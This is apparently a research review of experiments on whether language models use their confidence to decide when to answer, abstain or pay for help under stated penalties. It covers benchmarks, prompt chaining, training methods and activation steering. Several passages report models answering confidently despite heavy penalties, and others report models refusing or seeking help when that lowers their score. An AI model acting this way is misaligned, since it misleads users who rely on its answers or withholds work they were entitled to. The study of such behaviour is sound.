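| Model | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Score, own choices | Score, following own confidence |
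|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 0.47 | 0.12 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | 0.18 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.79 | 0.27 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
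| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 0.82 | 0.49 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.84 | 0.15 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

Comparing a model's actual score with the score it would have earned by following its own confidence shows how much of its loss comes from its choices and how much from its confidence. GPT-5-mini scored −0.537 but would have scored −0.087 by following its confidence, so most of its loss comes from its choices. The remaining 0.087 comes from overconfidence, because a calibrated model that follows its confidence answers only when it expects to score zero or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have scored −0.462, so more than half of its loss comes from miscalibrated confidence.

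GPT-5-nano's score of −0.004 is slightly worse than the zero a program would get by refusing every question. The model's stated confidence was so low that, under the rule, it should have abstained almost every time. GPQA Diamond provides stronger evidence against its choices. Its mean confidence there was 68% and its calibration error only 0.09, but at high penalties its choices matched the rule on just 0.5% of questions. It scored −0.274, whereas abstaining would have scored zero.

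*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same rigidity in frontier models. Even when they were explicitly allowed to abstain and wrong answers carried severe penalties, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a 10% error rate and a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that answers everything loses an average of about nine points per question.

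The wording of RiskEval's prompt may have added to the problem. It asks for the "best answer" before the confidence, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has already answered by the time it writes its confidence. But DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking, which reason before they reply, also kept answering nearly every question.

### Why the better-calibrated models looked less consistent

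The models near the top of the table, which have the lowest calibration error, do not have the highest policy consistency, as we would expect if good confidence led to good choices. The rank correlation between better calibration and higher consistency, computed from the table, is about −0.25. With ten models, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so this is weak evidence of any relationship.

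Overconfidence alone can produce a negative correlation between calibration and consistency. A model that answers every question, like the invented model B, looks more consistent when its stated confidence is higher, and on an exam this hard, high confidence also means poor calibration. If this explanation is right, mean confidence should predict consistency better than calibration does, and it does. Averaged over all penalties, consistency has a rank correlation of about 0.73 with mean confidence and −0.59 with better calibration.

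GPT-4.1-mini is the main exception, with 91% mean confidence and a consistency of only 0.15. This is probably due in part to the threshold, which is 90.9% at a penalty of 10. A model whose stated confidence is usually 90% therefore breaks the rule on nearly every answer, but by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1-mini's normalised regret, which accounts for the size of the miss, was the second lowest of the ten models.

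The table can't show whether calibration and sensible choices go together, because the choices hardly varied. It does show that a model can give fairly good confidence estimates, as GPT-5-nano did on GPQA Diamond, and still make choices that don't depend on them.

### Risk described in words

Other models do respond to risk in a different kind of experiment. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. One version of the prompt described the first answer as high-risk, another described the second as high-risk, and a third didn't mention risk. The models could not abstain. The researchers ran at least 10,000 trials for each estimate and measured how the decision criterion moved.

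GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction on all three tasks, from below −0.6 when the first answer was risky to above +0.6 when the second was. If a model has a d′ of 2 and sees equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a shift of that size reduces its use of the second answer from about 64% of cases to about 36%. The other two models' criteria also moved in the right direction on most comparisons, but some of the shifts were too small to be conclusive.

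A model could produce such a shift by switching some of its risky answers to safe ones at random, but that would make it worse at telling the sentences apart. If a model with a d′ of 2 switched 40% of its risky answers this way, its d′ would drop to about 1.3. In 23 of the 27 comparisons, Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′, which suggests that the models mainly gave up the risky answer where their evidence for it was weakest. Three of the four exceptions were GPT-5's, so the evidence that it switched selectively is weaker than the size of its shift implies.

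This result limits how far RiskEval's finding generalises, but doesn't contradict it. The prompts contained no numerical payoffs, so there was no correct criterion to compare the shifts with, and favouring one answer over another may be easier for a model than giving no answer. GPT-5 is also stronger than the mini and nano versions in RiskEval.

### Confidence, arithmetic or choice

A model that answers when it should abstain may have misjudged its chances, miscalculated the expected score, or never calculated it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four-option questions with payoffs that ranged from harsh to generous. Under the generous payoffs, even a blind guess had a positive expected score, so the best policy was never to refuse. The table shows how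 often three of the models refused questions from GPQA.

| Points for right / wrong | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Refuse everything | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 / −8 | Answer above 89% confidence | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 / −4 | Answer above 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 / −1 | Answer everything | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 / −1 | Answer everything | 3% | 6% | 3% |
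| 1 / 0 | Answer everything | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The models answered far too often at high risk and refused slightly too often at low risk. Refusals rose with the risk, most clearly for Claude, so these models were less rigid than those in RiskEval. But Claude still answered 58% of the questions in the top row, where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point.

To test the arithmetic alone, the researchers replaced the question with a gamble. One of four identical boxes holds a prize, and the model can open a box or decline under the same payoffs. The chance of success is obviously one in four, so the task needs no knowledge or self-assessment. The same three models now declined 93% to 100% of the time under the three harsh payoffs. They could compare expected scores well enough when the task required nothing else.

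For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, submitted to ICLR 2026, the researchers read 100 of the models' written replies to the science questions and 100 to the gambles. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the gamble replies but in only 4 of the question replies, all four times correctly. In the other 96 question replies, they relied on loose judgement. In one of these, the model gave its confidence as 95% and the penalty for a wrong answer was 8 points. It recommended refusing because the potential loss outweighed the gain, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

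This diagnosis suggests splitting the task, which prompt chaining does with three separate calls to the model. The first asks only for an answer. The second gives the model the question and that answer and asks how confident it is in the answer. The third supplies the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and asks whether to submit. With a penalty of 8, the average score of the six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31 points a question on GPQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on general-knowledge questions. A single prompt listing the same three steps did not consistently raise scores. The separate calls also raised the GPQA scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

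Even with chaining, the average score was −1.31, well below the zero that refusing every question would earn. This large remaining loss probably comes from errors in the models' stated confidence. For example, GPT-4o with chaining scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although a smaller penalty should make it easier to score well. It probably stated confidence between the two penalties' thresholds for answering, 80% and 89%, on many answers that were right only about half the time. It would then have refused those answers at a penalty of 8 and submitted them at a penalty of 4.

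When payoffs were generous, chaining slightly lowered average scores because the models still refused some questions and lost the points that guessing would have earned on average. Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

### Paying for help at a certain loss

Expected-score calculations depend on the model's confidence, which the experimenter may have measured badly. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026, preprint) avoids this problem with a choice in which confidence is irrelevant. A model can answer a four-option question itself or give up points to use an expert's answer. A right answer from either source earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, using the expert's answer leaves the model with at most −0.5, while its own answer can't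 score below zero.

Many models failed this test, though by no means all. All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still sometimes asked for help at that setting, on 21% to 94% of trials. In a wider check of 46 models, including some commercial ones, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time and 16 more than half the time.

When the deduction for asking is smaller, asking makes sense if the model's confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus that deduction. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the deduction is 0.1 points, the threshold is 70%. The researchers measured token-probability confidence in a separate prompt without the expert and rescaled it using other questions. They then tested 54 combinations of expert accuracy and point deductions.

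In every model, confidence was related to whether it asked the expert. When there was no penalty for waiting, the models asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. The expert's accuracy and the waiting penalty had little effect on asking, or an effect in the wrong direction. With no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. A waiting penalty of 0.1 points should have reduced asking, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points.

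In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, these models have some control sensitivity, but their criterion, the confidence they require before answering, doesn't change with the payoffs. RiskEval couldn't have detected this pattern, because its models almost never declined to answer. The help-seeking study could detect it, partly because the researchers had selected models that asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when asking carried no penalty.

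The wording of the offer also affected how often models asked for help. Five of the seven models asked 1 to 23 percentage points more often when the offer added that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points deducted. Mentioning a wait seems to have prompted some models to ask for help even though it didn't change the payoffs.

Arithmetic was a weakness here, unlike in the box gamble. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action on only 59% to 69% of trials, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, the figure rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. The models were small (at most 32 billion parameters), and You and colleagues switched off their reasoning and read the decision from the first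 token of the reply, so the models could not write out the calculation first. In the box gamble, GPT-4o and the others wrote out their reasoning before deciding.

### Instructions and outside rules

RiskEval tested the simplest remedy by adding an instruction to a second version of the prompt, which told the model to use its stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain when that confidence was too low. Abstention, regret and policy consistency barely changed. The single three-step prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also failed. In both cases the model had to answer, assess itself and decide within one reply.

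Supplying the result of the calculation in the same prompt can even make models less accurate. When You and colleagues added a table with the model's confidence and the expected score of asking, the accuracy of the three tested models' own answers fell. In the original setting it fell by 6 to 36 percentage points, far more than when unrelated text of the same length was added. Only one model's overall score rose in that setting, and the gain could have been due to chance.

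The last column of the RiskEval table simulates an outside program that decides whether to answer by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence. All ten models score higher with it on Humanity's Last Exam, but the rule can lower scores when a model is underconfident. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano gave an average confidence of 81% although nearly all its answers were right. It scored 0.434 over all penalties when it decided for itself whether to answer, and the rule would have lowered that to 0.425.

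A rule that decides for a model can succeed without good information about individual answers. You et al. let eight small models either answer trivia questions themselves or consult a larger model, then compared their decisions with those of a program that used their rescaled stated confidence. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question. A simpler program, which ignored the question and used each model's average accuracy, did as well or slightly better. The gain therefore came from weighing the points at stake correctly, and the models' confidence on individual questions added nothing measurable.

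Better-calibrated confidence does improve scores when the procedure forces the choice to depend on it. In the second step of prompt chaining, Wu, Tam and colleagues compared showing the model only the letter of its answer with showing its full reasoning as well. Showing only the letter produced better-calibrated confidence, perhaps because a model's own argument makes its answer look more convincing, and it also led to higher final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. The RiskEval prompt did not make the choice depend on the stated confidence, so improving that confidence alone would have been unlikely to help.

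### Training the confidence

Developers can instead change the model itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewards an answer given with confidence p as follows:

2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong.

This reward equals the ordinary grade (one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one) minus the answer's Brier score. If a model states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is 2pq − p². The maximum, q², occurs when p equals q. A model therefore does best by being right as often as possible and reporting its chances truthfully.

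After this training, the model reported low confidence in most of its wrong answers, whereas confident errors had been common before. Measurements of the model's internal activations suggest that the information was already present and that training made the model better at expressing it as a number. An outside rule would be able to screen such a model's answers more easily. But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, with no credit for abstaining, so it does not directly encourage the model to act on low confidence.

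### Training the choice

Kalai and colleagues proposed writing the threshold into the question, and they call the corresponding ability behavioural calibration. A model has this ability if, for any threshold t the user specifies, it gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. It doesn't need to state a percentage. They offer this as an objective test and leave open whether existing models pass it. One advantage is that the same policy is best at every threshold, so developers wouldn't have to choose one level of caution for all users.

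*Honesty over Accuracy* introduces Reinforced Hesitation, an early training method that adds a penalty for wrong answers to the reward and produces a separate model for each penalty. Each model tends to do best when the test penalty is close to its training penalty. The researchers also chain the models, so that the most cautious one gets a question first and passes it to a bolder one if it abstains. This gives useful control over risk, but the person who picks the model sets the threshold, so it doesn't show that a model can read a new penalty and adjust to it.

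According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a preprint from October, earlier attempts to train one model for many confidence targets failed because the model didn't distinguish between the targets. The preprint presents RLEC, a training method with a redesigned reward, as the first to succeed. This claim is new and needs independent replication.

RLEC's target also differs slightly from the answer-or-abstain threshold because the user asks for a minimum accuracy among the answered questions as a group. Suppose a model is 95% sure of ten answers and 65% sure of ten others. Submitting all 20 would meet an 80% accuracy target in expectation, but an 80% confidence threshold would withhold the second ten.

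Training a model to abstain may improve its answers more than its ability to tell when they are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares TruthRL, a method that rewards abstention during training, with an outside filter applied to the same model without that training. Both systems answered the same share of questions, so neither could look safer just by refusing more. TruthRL was better at both answering and separating right answers from wrong ones when the filter used a basic confidence measure. When the filter used a stronger measure, TruthRL's advantage in separating right from wrong answers largely disappeared, and most of its remaining advantage came from better answering.

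*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested trained models on two sets of trivia questions, at two thresholds not used in training. The clearest gain came from a learned selector, which chooses which answer to submit. On TriviaQA, one of the two sets, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors than a calibrated confidence filter. The researchers treat this as progress in selecting answers, not as evidence that a model abstains reliably across datasets.

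The help-seeking study has the most detailed comparison of confidence and choice before and after training. You and colleagues used three different training objectives to fine-tune three models to ask for help only when the benefit outweighed the penalty for asking. Training improved the models' choices but left their confidence roughly unchanged. On new questions, regret fell by 59% to 87%, while calibration error changed little, by between −0.020 and +0.034. The models' accuracy when answering alone changed by no more than about one percentage point.

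After training, the models lost fewer points overall, but their choices also became less consistent across offers with the same expected score. The researchers grouped such offers, for instance pairing a less accurate expert with a more accurate one for whom correspondingly more points were deducted, and checked whether a model made the same choice throughout each group. Choices differed within 5% to 10% of the groups before training and within 11% to 31% afterward.

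A control experiment casts doubt on how much the models learned about prices. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers shuffled the terms in the training prompts so that they no longer matched the correct decisions. The model couldn't learn from these prompts how to weigh accuracy against cost, yet its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% under the same method with unshuffled terms. More than half of the improvement may therefore reflect a general change of habit, such as asking less often. The model trained on shuffled terms was also almost perfectly consistent, making different choices in fewer than 1% of the groups, because its decisions hardly depended on the terms.

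## Experiments that trace confidence into the choice to abstain

A model that ignores penalties may still use its confidence to decide which questions to skip. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in four phases. They measured confidence when models had to answer, let the models abstain, altered one model's internal activations, and told the models which confidence threshold to use. They did not award or deduct points in any phase.

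The main results are for GPT-4o. The researchers repeated most of the work with Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-Next 80B. They used only Gemma for the third phase, which requires access to a model's activations. None of the four is a reasoning model, and all are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

### Confidence without an abstention option

The researchers converted questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice. A smaller model wrote three wrong options for each question, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the right answer was Michael Sugeno and the wrong options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The prompt required a single digit from 1 to 4, and GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right.

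The researchers took the probability of the chosen digit as the model's confidence and adjusted it with temperature scaling. This method divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which they chose to minimise calibration error on 1,000 other questions. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which reduces a 1,000 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two options to about 5 to 1. DeepSeek's raw probabilities were so extreme that its constant was 29.3, which reduces the same ratio to about 1.3 to 1.

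It is unclear how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o in describing the calibration step, but a supplementary table gives 0.746 on the test questions. Two samples of 1,000 questions should not differ that much by chance. The other three models show similar gaps, with test values between 0.63 and 0.70. The lower figures are safer to use because they come from the questions on which the models later chose whether to abstain.

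### Free abstention

In the second phase, the models received the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt stated that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct option and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly.

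GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%, compared with 63.7% if it had abstained at random. Assuming it would otherwise have given its first-phase answers, it withheld about 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. These figures are approximate because its first choice stayed the most probable of the four real options on only 82% of questions. Under the answer-or-abstain rule, this pattern scores higher than both answering every question and abstaining on every question only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.5 and 2.2 points.

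Confidence was a better predictor of when GPT-4o abstained than the three other measures tested: the question's difficulty, its similarity to Wikipedia text retrieved for it (a rough measure of how accessible the relevant knowledge is), and a numerical summary of its wording and topic. Confidence alone improved the fit of the regression by 10.6% over a baseline that used only the overall abstention rate. The other measures improved it by 0.5% to 1.9%.

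In a regression with all the predictors, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, which the researchers describe as about ten times that of any rival. With an effect of this size, one standard deviation more confidence cuts the odds of abstaining by about 63%. The lead over the strongest of the ten wording-and-topic components is probably smaller than tenfold, because the test statistics for the two are 10.6 and 4.0. The rival measures were also crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which were scored as zero, and the ten components captured only 23% of the variation in the full summary.

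The fitted curve puts GPT-4o's implicit threshold near 77%, with a policy temperature of about 0.2. The curve's slope is gentle enough that the model would abstain about 27% of the time even at 97% confidence. The 77% estimate is uncertain. It comes from a regression that also includes difficulty, whereas the coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. Difficulty hardly matters as a predictor, so adding it should not move the threshold by 20 points.

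Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models, although they abstained at very different rates.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Abstention rate | Accuracy when answering | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

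The fourth column shows right answers as a share of all answers given. For Gemma and Qwen, the text of the paper gives slightly higher figures (60.5% and 73.1%) that don't match its own response rates.

### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, if some other property of the question affected both. In the third phase, the researchers therefore intervened on Gemma's activations. They built the steering direction as follows:

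1. They gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the second-phase prompt and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer.
2. They kept only the questions Gemma answered correctly, so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. For each question, they subtracted Gemma's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer.
4. From the 75 questions with the largest difference and the 75 with the smallest, they picked 25 each, so that the digits 1 to 4 were about equally common in both groups. Mean confidence in the best answer was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second.
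5. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first.

Adding the resulting direction should push Gemma towards the high-confidence state, and subtracting it should push Gemma towards the low-confidence state. The researchers scaled the direction to 3% of the size of the activations, multiplied it by up to 2, and applied it at one layer at a time while Gemma responded to 500 new questions.

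Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, its abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. The rate changed steadily with steering strength, and opposite directions had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the changes. However, the researchers report no control using a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much an arbitrary disturbance changes abstention.

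Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Its answers were right 59.2% of the time when it answered 33.5% of the questions, and 53.7% of the time when it answered 93%.

It is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The researchers built it from trials that already offered abstention and sorted them partly by the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore represent a leaning towards or away from the fifth option, which would change abstention even if Gemma's confidence in its answer played no part. The researchers chose these trials because steering directions are normally taken from the context in which they are applied, and because confidence is used there in deciding whether to abstain.

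High-confidence steering also raised Gemma's confidence in its best answer, as the researchers' account predicts. But the probabilities of the five options add up to one, so lowering the probability of abstention automatically raises the others. A cleaner test would build the steering direction from activations in the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, and check whether it changes abstention in the second.

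### What the mediation analysis adds

Steering might reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence or by lowering the confidence it requires before answering. The researchers tried to separate these routes with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate variable. They used two such variables. The first is

confidence shift = change in confidence in the best answer − change in confidence in abstaining.

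The second, the policy shift, compares two fitted curves that relate confidence to abstention, one with steering and one without. For each question, it is the difference between the abstention rates the two curves predict at the same confidence.

The size of each route is the effect of steering on the intermediate variable multiplied by that variable's effect on abstention. One unit of steering strength increased the confidence shift by 0.11, and each unit of confidence shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Multiplying the unrounded values gives −0.55 for the confidence route, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy route accounted for −0.22, or 26.2%.

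The researchers treat these percentages as relative sizes, not shares of a whole, and explain that effects on the log-odds scale need not sum to the total. After they accounted for both routes, a direct effect of −0.32 remained. This is another 39% of the total effect, which brings the sum of the three percentages to more than 130%.

The causal interpretation also holds only if steering changes confidence before confidence changes the choice, and if no unmeasured factor distorts the relationships among the three. The researchers compared each question's results with and without steering, which removes stable differences between questions. When they also controlled for difficulty, the share of steering's effect on the choice that passed through confidence was about 71%.

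A more basic problem is that the confidence shift is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gave the most probable digit, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than its best answer. The confidence shift measures the change in the gap between those two probabilities. Without steering, the best answer averaged 37% and the fifth option 25%. On a question with that 12-point gap, any steering that reduces the gap by more than 12 points produces an abstention by definition.

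The 67.1% is therefore weak evidence that an earlier estimate of confidence causes the choice. The location of the effect is more informative, because steering worked best at layer 31, about halfway through the model. This suggests that steering altered something Gemma computes well before the output.

### Thresholds the model is told to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted the model to silently rate the probability that its answer was correct, from 0 to 100. They instructed it to give the answer if the rating was above a stated threshold and otherwise to choose 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They ran all 1,000 questions at 11 thresholds from 0% to 100%.

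GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often on questions where its first-phase confidence was high. The two standardised effects were about equal (1.03 and 1.09). The researchers used first-phase confidence because the answer probabilities in the fourth phase already reflected the instruction, so using those would have meant predicting the decision partly from itself.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, it would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold passed its confidence. The fitted switching point for GPT-4o is instead

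stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. At 50% confidence, the formula has it abstaining slightly more than half the time under a threshold of 0%, which amounts to an instruction to answer everything. The switch was also gradual. Raising the threshold by 31 points from the switching point increased abstention only from 50% to 73%.

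Stricter thresholds made the answers only slightly more accurate. Each ten-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 points, or about 11 points over the whole range. If a calibrated model followed a 90% threshold, at least 90% of its answers would be right.

The multiplier on confidence would be 1 in a model that followed the instruction exactly. It was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. The researchers call DeepSeek essentially well calibrated because, at 80% confidence, it switches from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 75.7%. This figure leaves out the difficulty term in their formula, which adds about 21 points for a question of average difficulty. Including that term raises the switching point to about 96%, so on such questions DeepSeek tended to answer even when the threshold was well above its confidence.

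With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so high abstention did not depend on one unusual wording. But because the researchers selected the prompt for high abstention at the top threshold, the result shows that Gemma can follow thresholds under a suitable wording and is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

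The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B, which almost never abstained, so their conclusion that models in general use confidence to control abstention should be limited to cases where the prompt leads a model to abstain on a fair share of questions. In those cases, confidence helps predict which questions the model abstains on.

### The separate contribution of stated confidence

The researchers also measured stated confidence in a separate pass, where they showed each model the question, the options and its own first-phase answer, and asked it to choose one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These grades, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, were worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

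Stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence and the rival predictors. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding stated confidence raised the improvement in fit from 15.3% to 21.5%. Token-probability confidence also improved predictions based on stated confidence, and the two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). When the instructions set a confidence threshold, stated confidence again improved the prediction in every model, although the gain for DeepSeek was tiny.

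Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a readiness to answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Kumaran's later preprint examines this possibility. The four-phase study supports the narrower conclusion that neither measure captures everything that affects the choice to abstain.

Gemma's activations support the same conclusion. The researchers recorded them just before the first-phase answer, when the model had no option to abstain. A linear readout of these activations partly reconstructed both confidence measures. The activations also predicted later abstention after the researchers controlled for both measures, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the two confidence measures together. The researchers could not identify the extra predictive information in the activations. Difficulty, wording and the spread of probability over the four answers explained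 little of it. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a readout trained to predict correctness added nothing to the two confidence measures.

### Instructed thresholds and stated penalties

These results seem to conflict with *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, where models taking the RiskEval test answered nearly everything, whatever the penalty. The experiments differ in several ways at once. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, by Wu and colleagues, falls between them because it combines stated payoffs with four-option questions.

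| Experiment | What the prompt supplies | Form of the reply | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskEval | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer in the model's own words, with stated confidence | Almost none at any penalty |
| Wu and colleagues | Points for right, wrong and refused answers | Written reasoning, then a letter | 4% to 7% for GPT-4o under harsh payoffs |
| Kumaran and colleagues, second phase | Advice to be careful | One digit | 27% to 82%, depending on the model |
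| Kumaran and colleagues, fourth phase | Confidence threshold | One digit | Rises with the threshold |

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence affects which questions a model skips, while RiskEval tested whether the penalty changes how many it skips. A model can skip the questions it is least confident about without changing how many it skips when the penalty changes. For example, You and colleagues found that models asked for help on the questions they were least confident about but hardly responded to the cost. That study also used rescaled token-probability confidence from a separate prompt, so RiskEval's reliance on stated confidence cannot fully explain the conflict.

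The RiskEval researchers allow that a model's internal probability, which they did not measure, might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence. But to justify answering nearly everything at a penalty of 100, that probability would have to be about 99% or higher on almost every question, including those from Humanity's Last Exam that the models mostly got wrong.

Differences between models are not a sufficient explanation either. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions in the second phase of the four-phase study, but on very few GPQA questions under the harsh payoffs used by Wu and colleagues. Both experiments used four-option questions and listed abstention as a further option. Question difficulty should have made GPT-4o abstain more on GPQA, where its scores imply that it got only about 52% of the questions right, compared with 63.7% in the four-phase study. The remaining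 possible explanations are the wording of the prompt, the type of question and the written reasoning, which may commit a model to its answer.

Differences in prompt wording may well explain why the results differ. Kumaran and colleagues told models that some questions had no correct option and that caution was better, whereas RiskEval's prompt asked for the model's best answer. Gemma responded differently to the same instructed thresholds when the phrasing changed, and under the first phrasing it behaved much like the models in RiskEval. RiskEval tested only one change of wording, an instruction to use confidence when deciding, which had almost no effect.

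Another possibility is that models can apply a threshold but don't work one out from a penalty. In the fourth phase, a model only had to compare its confidence with a number in the prompt, whereas in RiskEval it first had to derive the threshold from the penalty. The added instruction to use confidence didn't supply the threshold, so its failure doesn't rule this out.

The evidence is indirect. The models Wu and colleagues tested could weigh payoffs in a simple gamble but rarely did so when they also had to answer a question, which suggests that models often fail to derive the threshold even when they can do the arithmetic. Prompt chaining raised their scores, but it also made them state their confidence before deciding, so we can't attribute the improvement to the calculation alone.

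Training studies suggest that stating a penalty or threshold in the prompt is not enough to teach a model when to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for a single penalty outperformed one model trained to adjust to whatever penalty it was given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* put a requested threshold in the prompt and trained Qwen3-14B with a penalty for mistakes that either matched that threshold or stayed at 0.75. It found no consistent gain from matching them, but each training run used only 504 questions, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

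A direct test would give one model the same questions under three prompts, with one stating a penalty of 4, one stating a threshold of 80%, and one stating both. If the model abstained more only when the prompt included the threshold, its difficulty would be in deriving the threshold from the penalty. If it kept answering under all three prompts, as Gemma mostly did with its first prompt, its difficulty would be in acting on a threshold at all. None of the three groups (the RiskEval researchers, Wu and colleagues, and Kumaran and colleagues) ran this comparison.

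## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or commitment

In the four-phase study, stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence. In a June 2026 preprint, Kumaran asks what this extra information is. A high rating should mean the answer is probably right, but it could instead mean the model is ready to commit to the answer, whether or not it is right.

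The model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence on the ten-step scale from the four-phase study. In a final call, it either commits, which would show the answer to a (fictitious) user, or abstains. The earlier prompts don't mention this choice, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit it. The model neither gains nor loses points for its choice, but the prompt repeats the earlier study's advice to be careful.

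Without written reasoning, four models answered questions from the four-option version of SimpleQA and ten-option science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. They abstained on 6% to 83% of the questions, always more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The table gives the AUROC of each confidence measure for predicting whether the answer is right and whether the model commits to it.

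| Model and questions | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: choice | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
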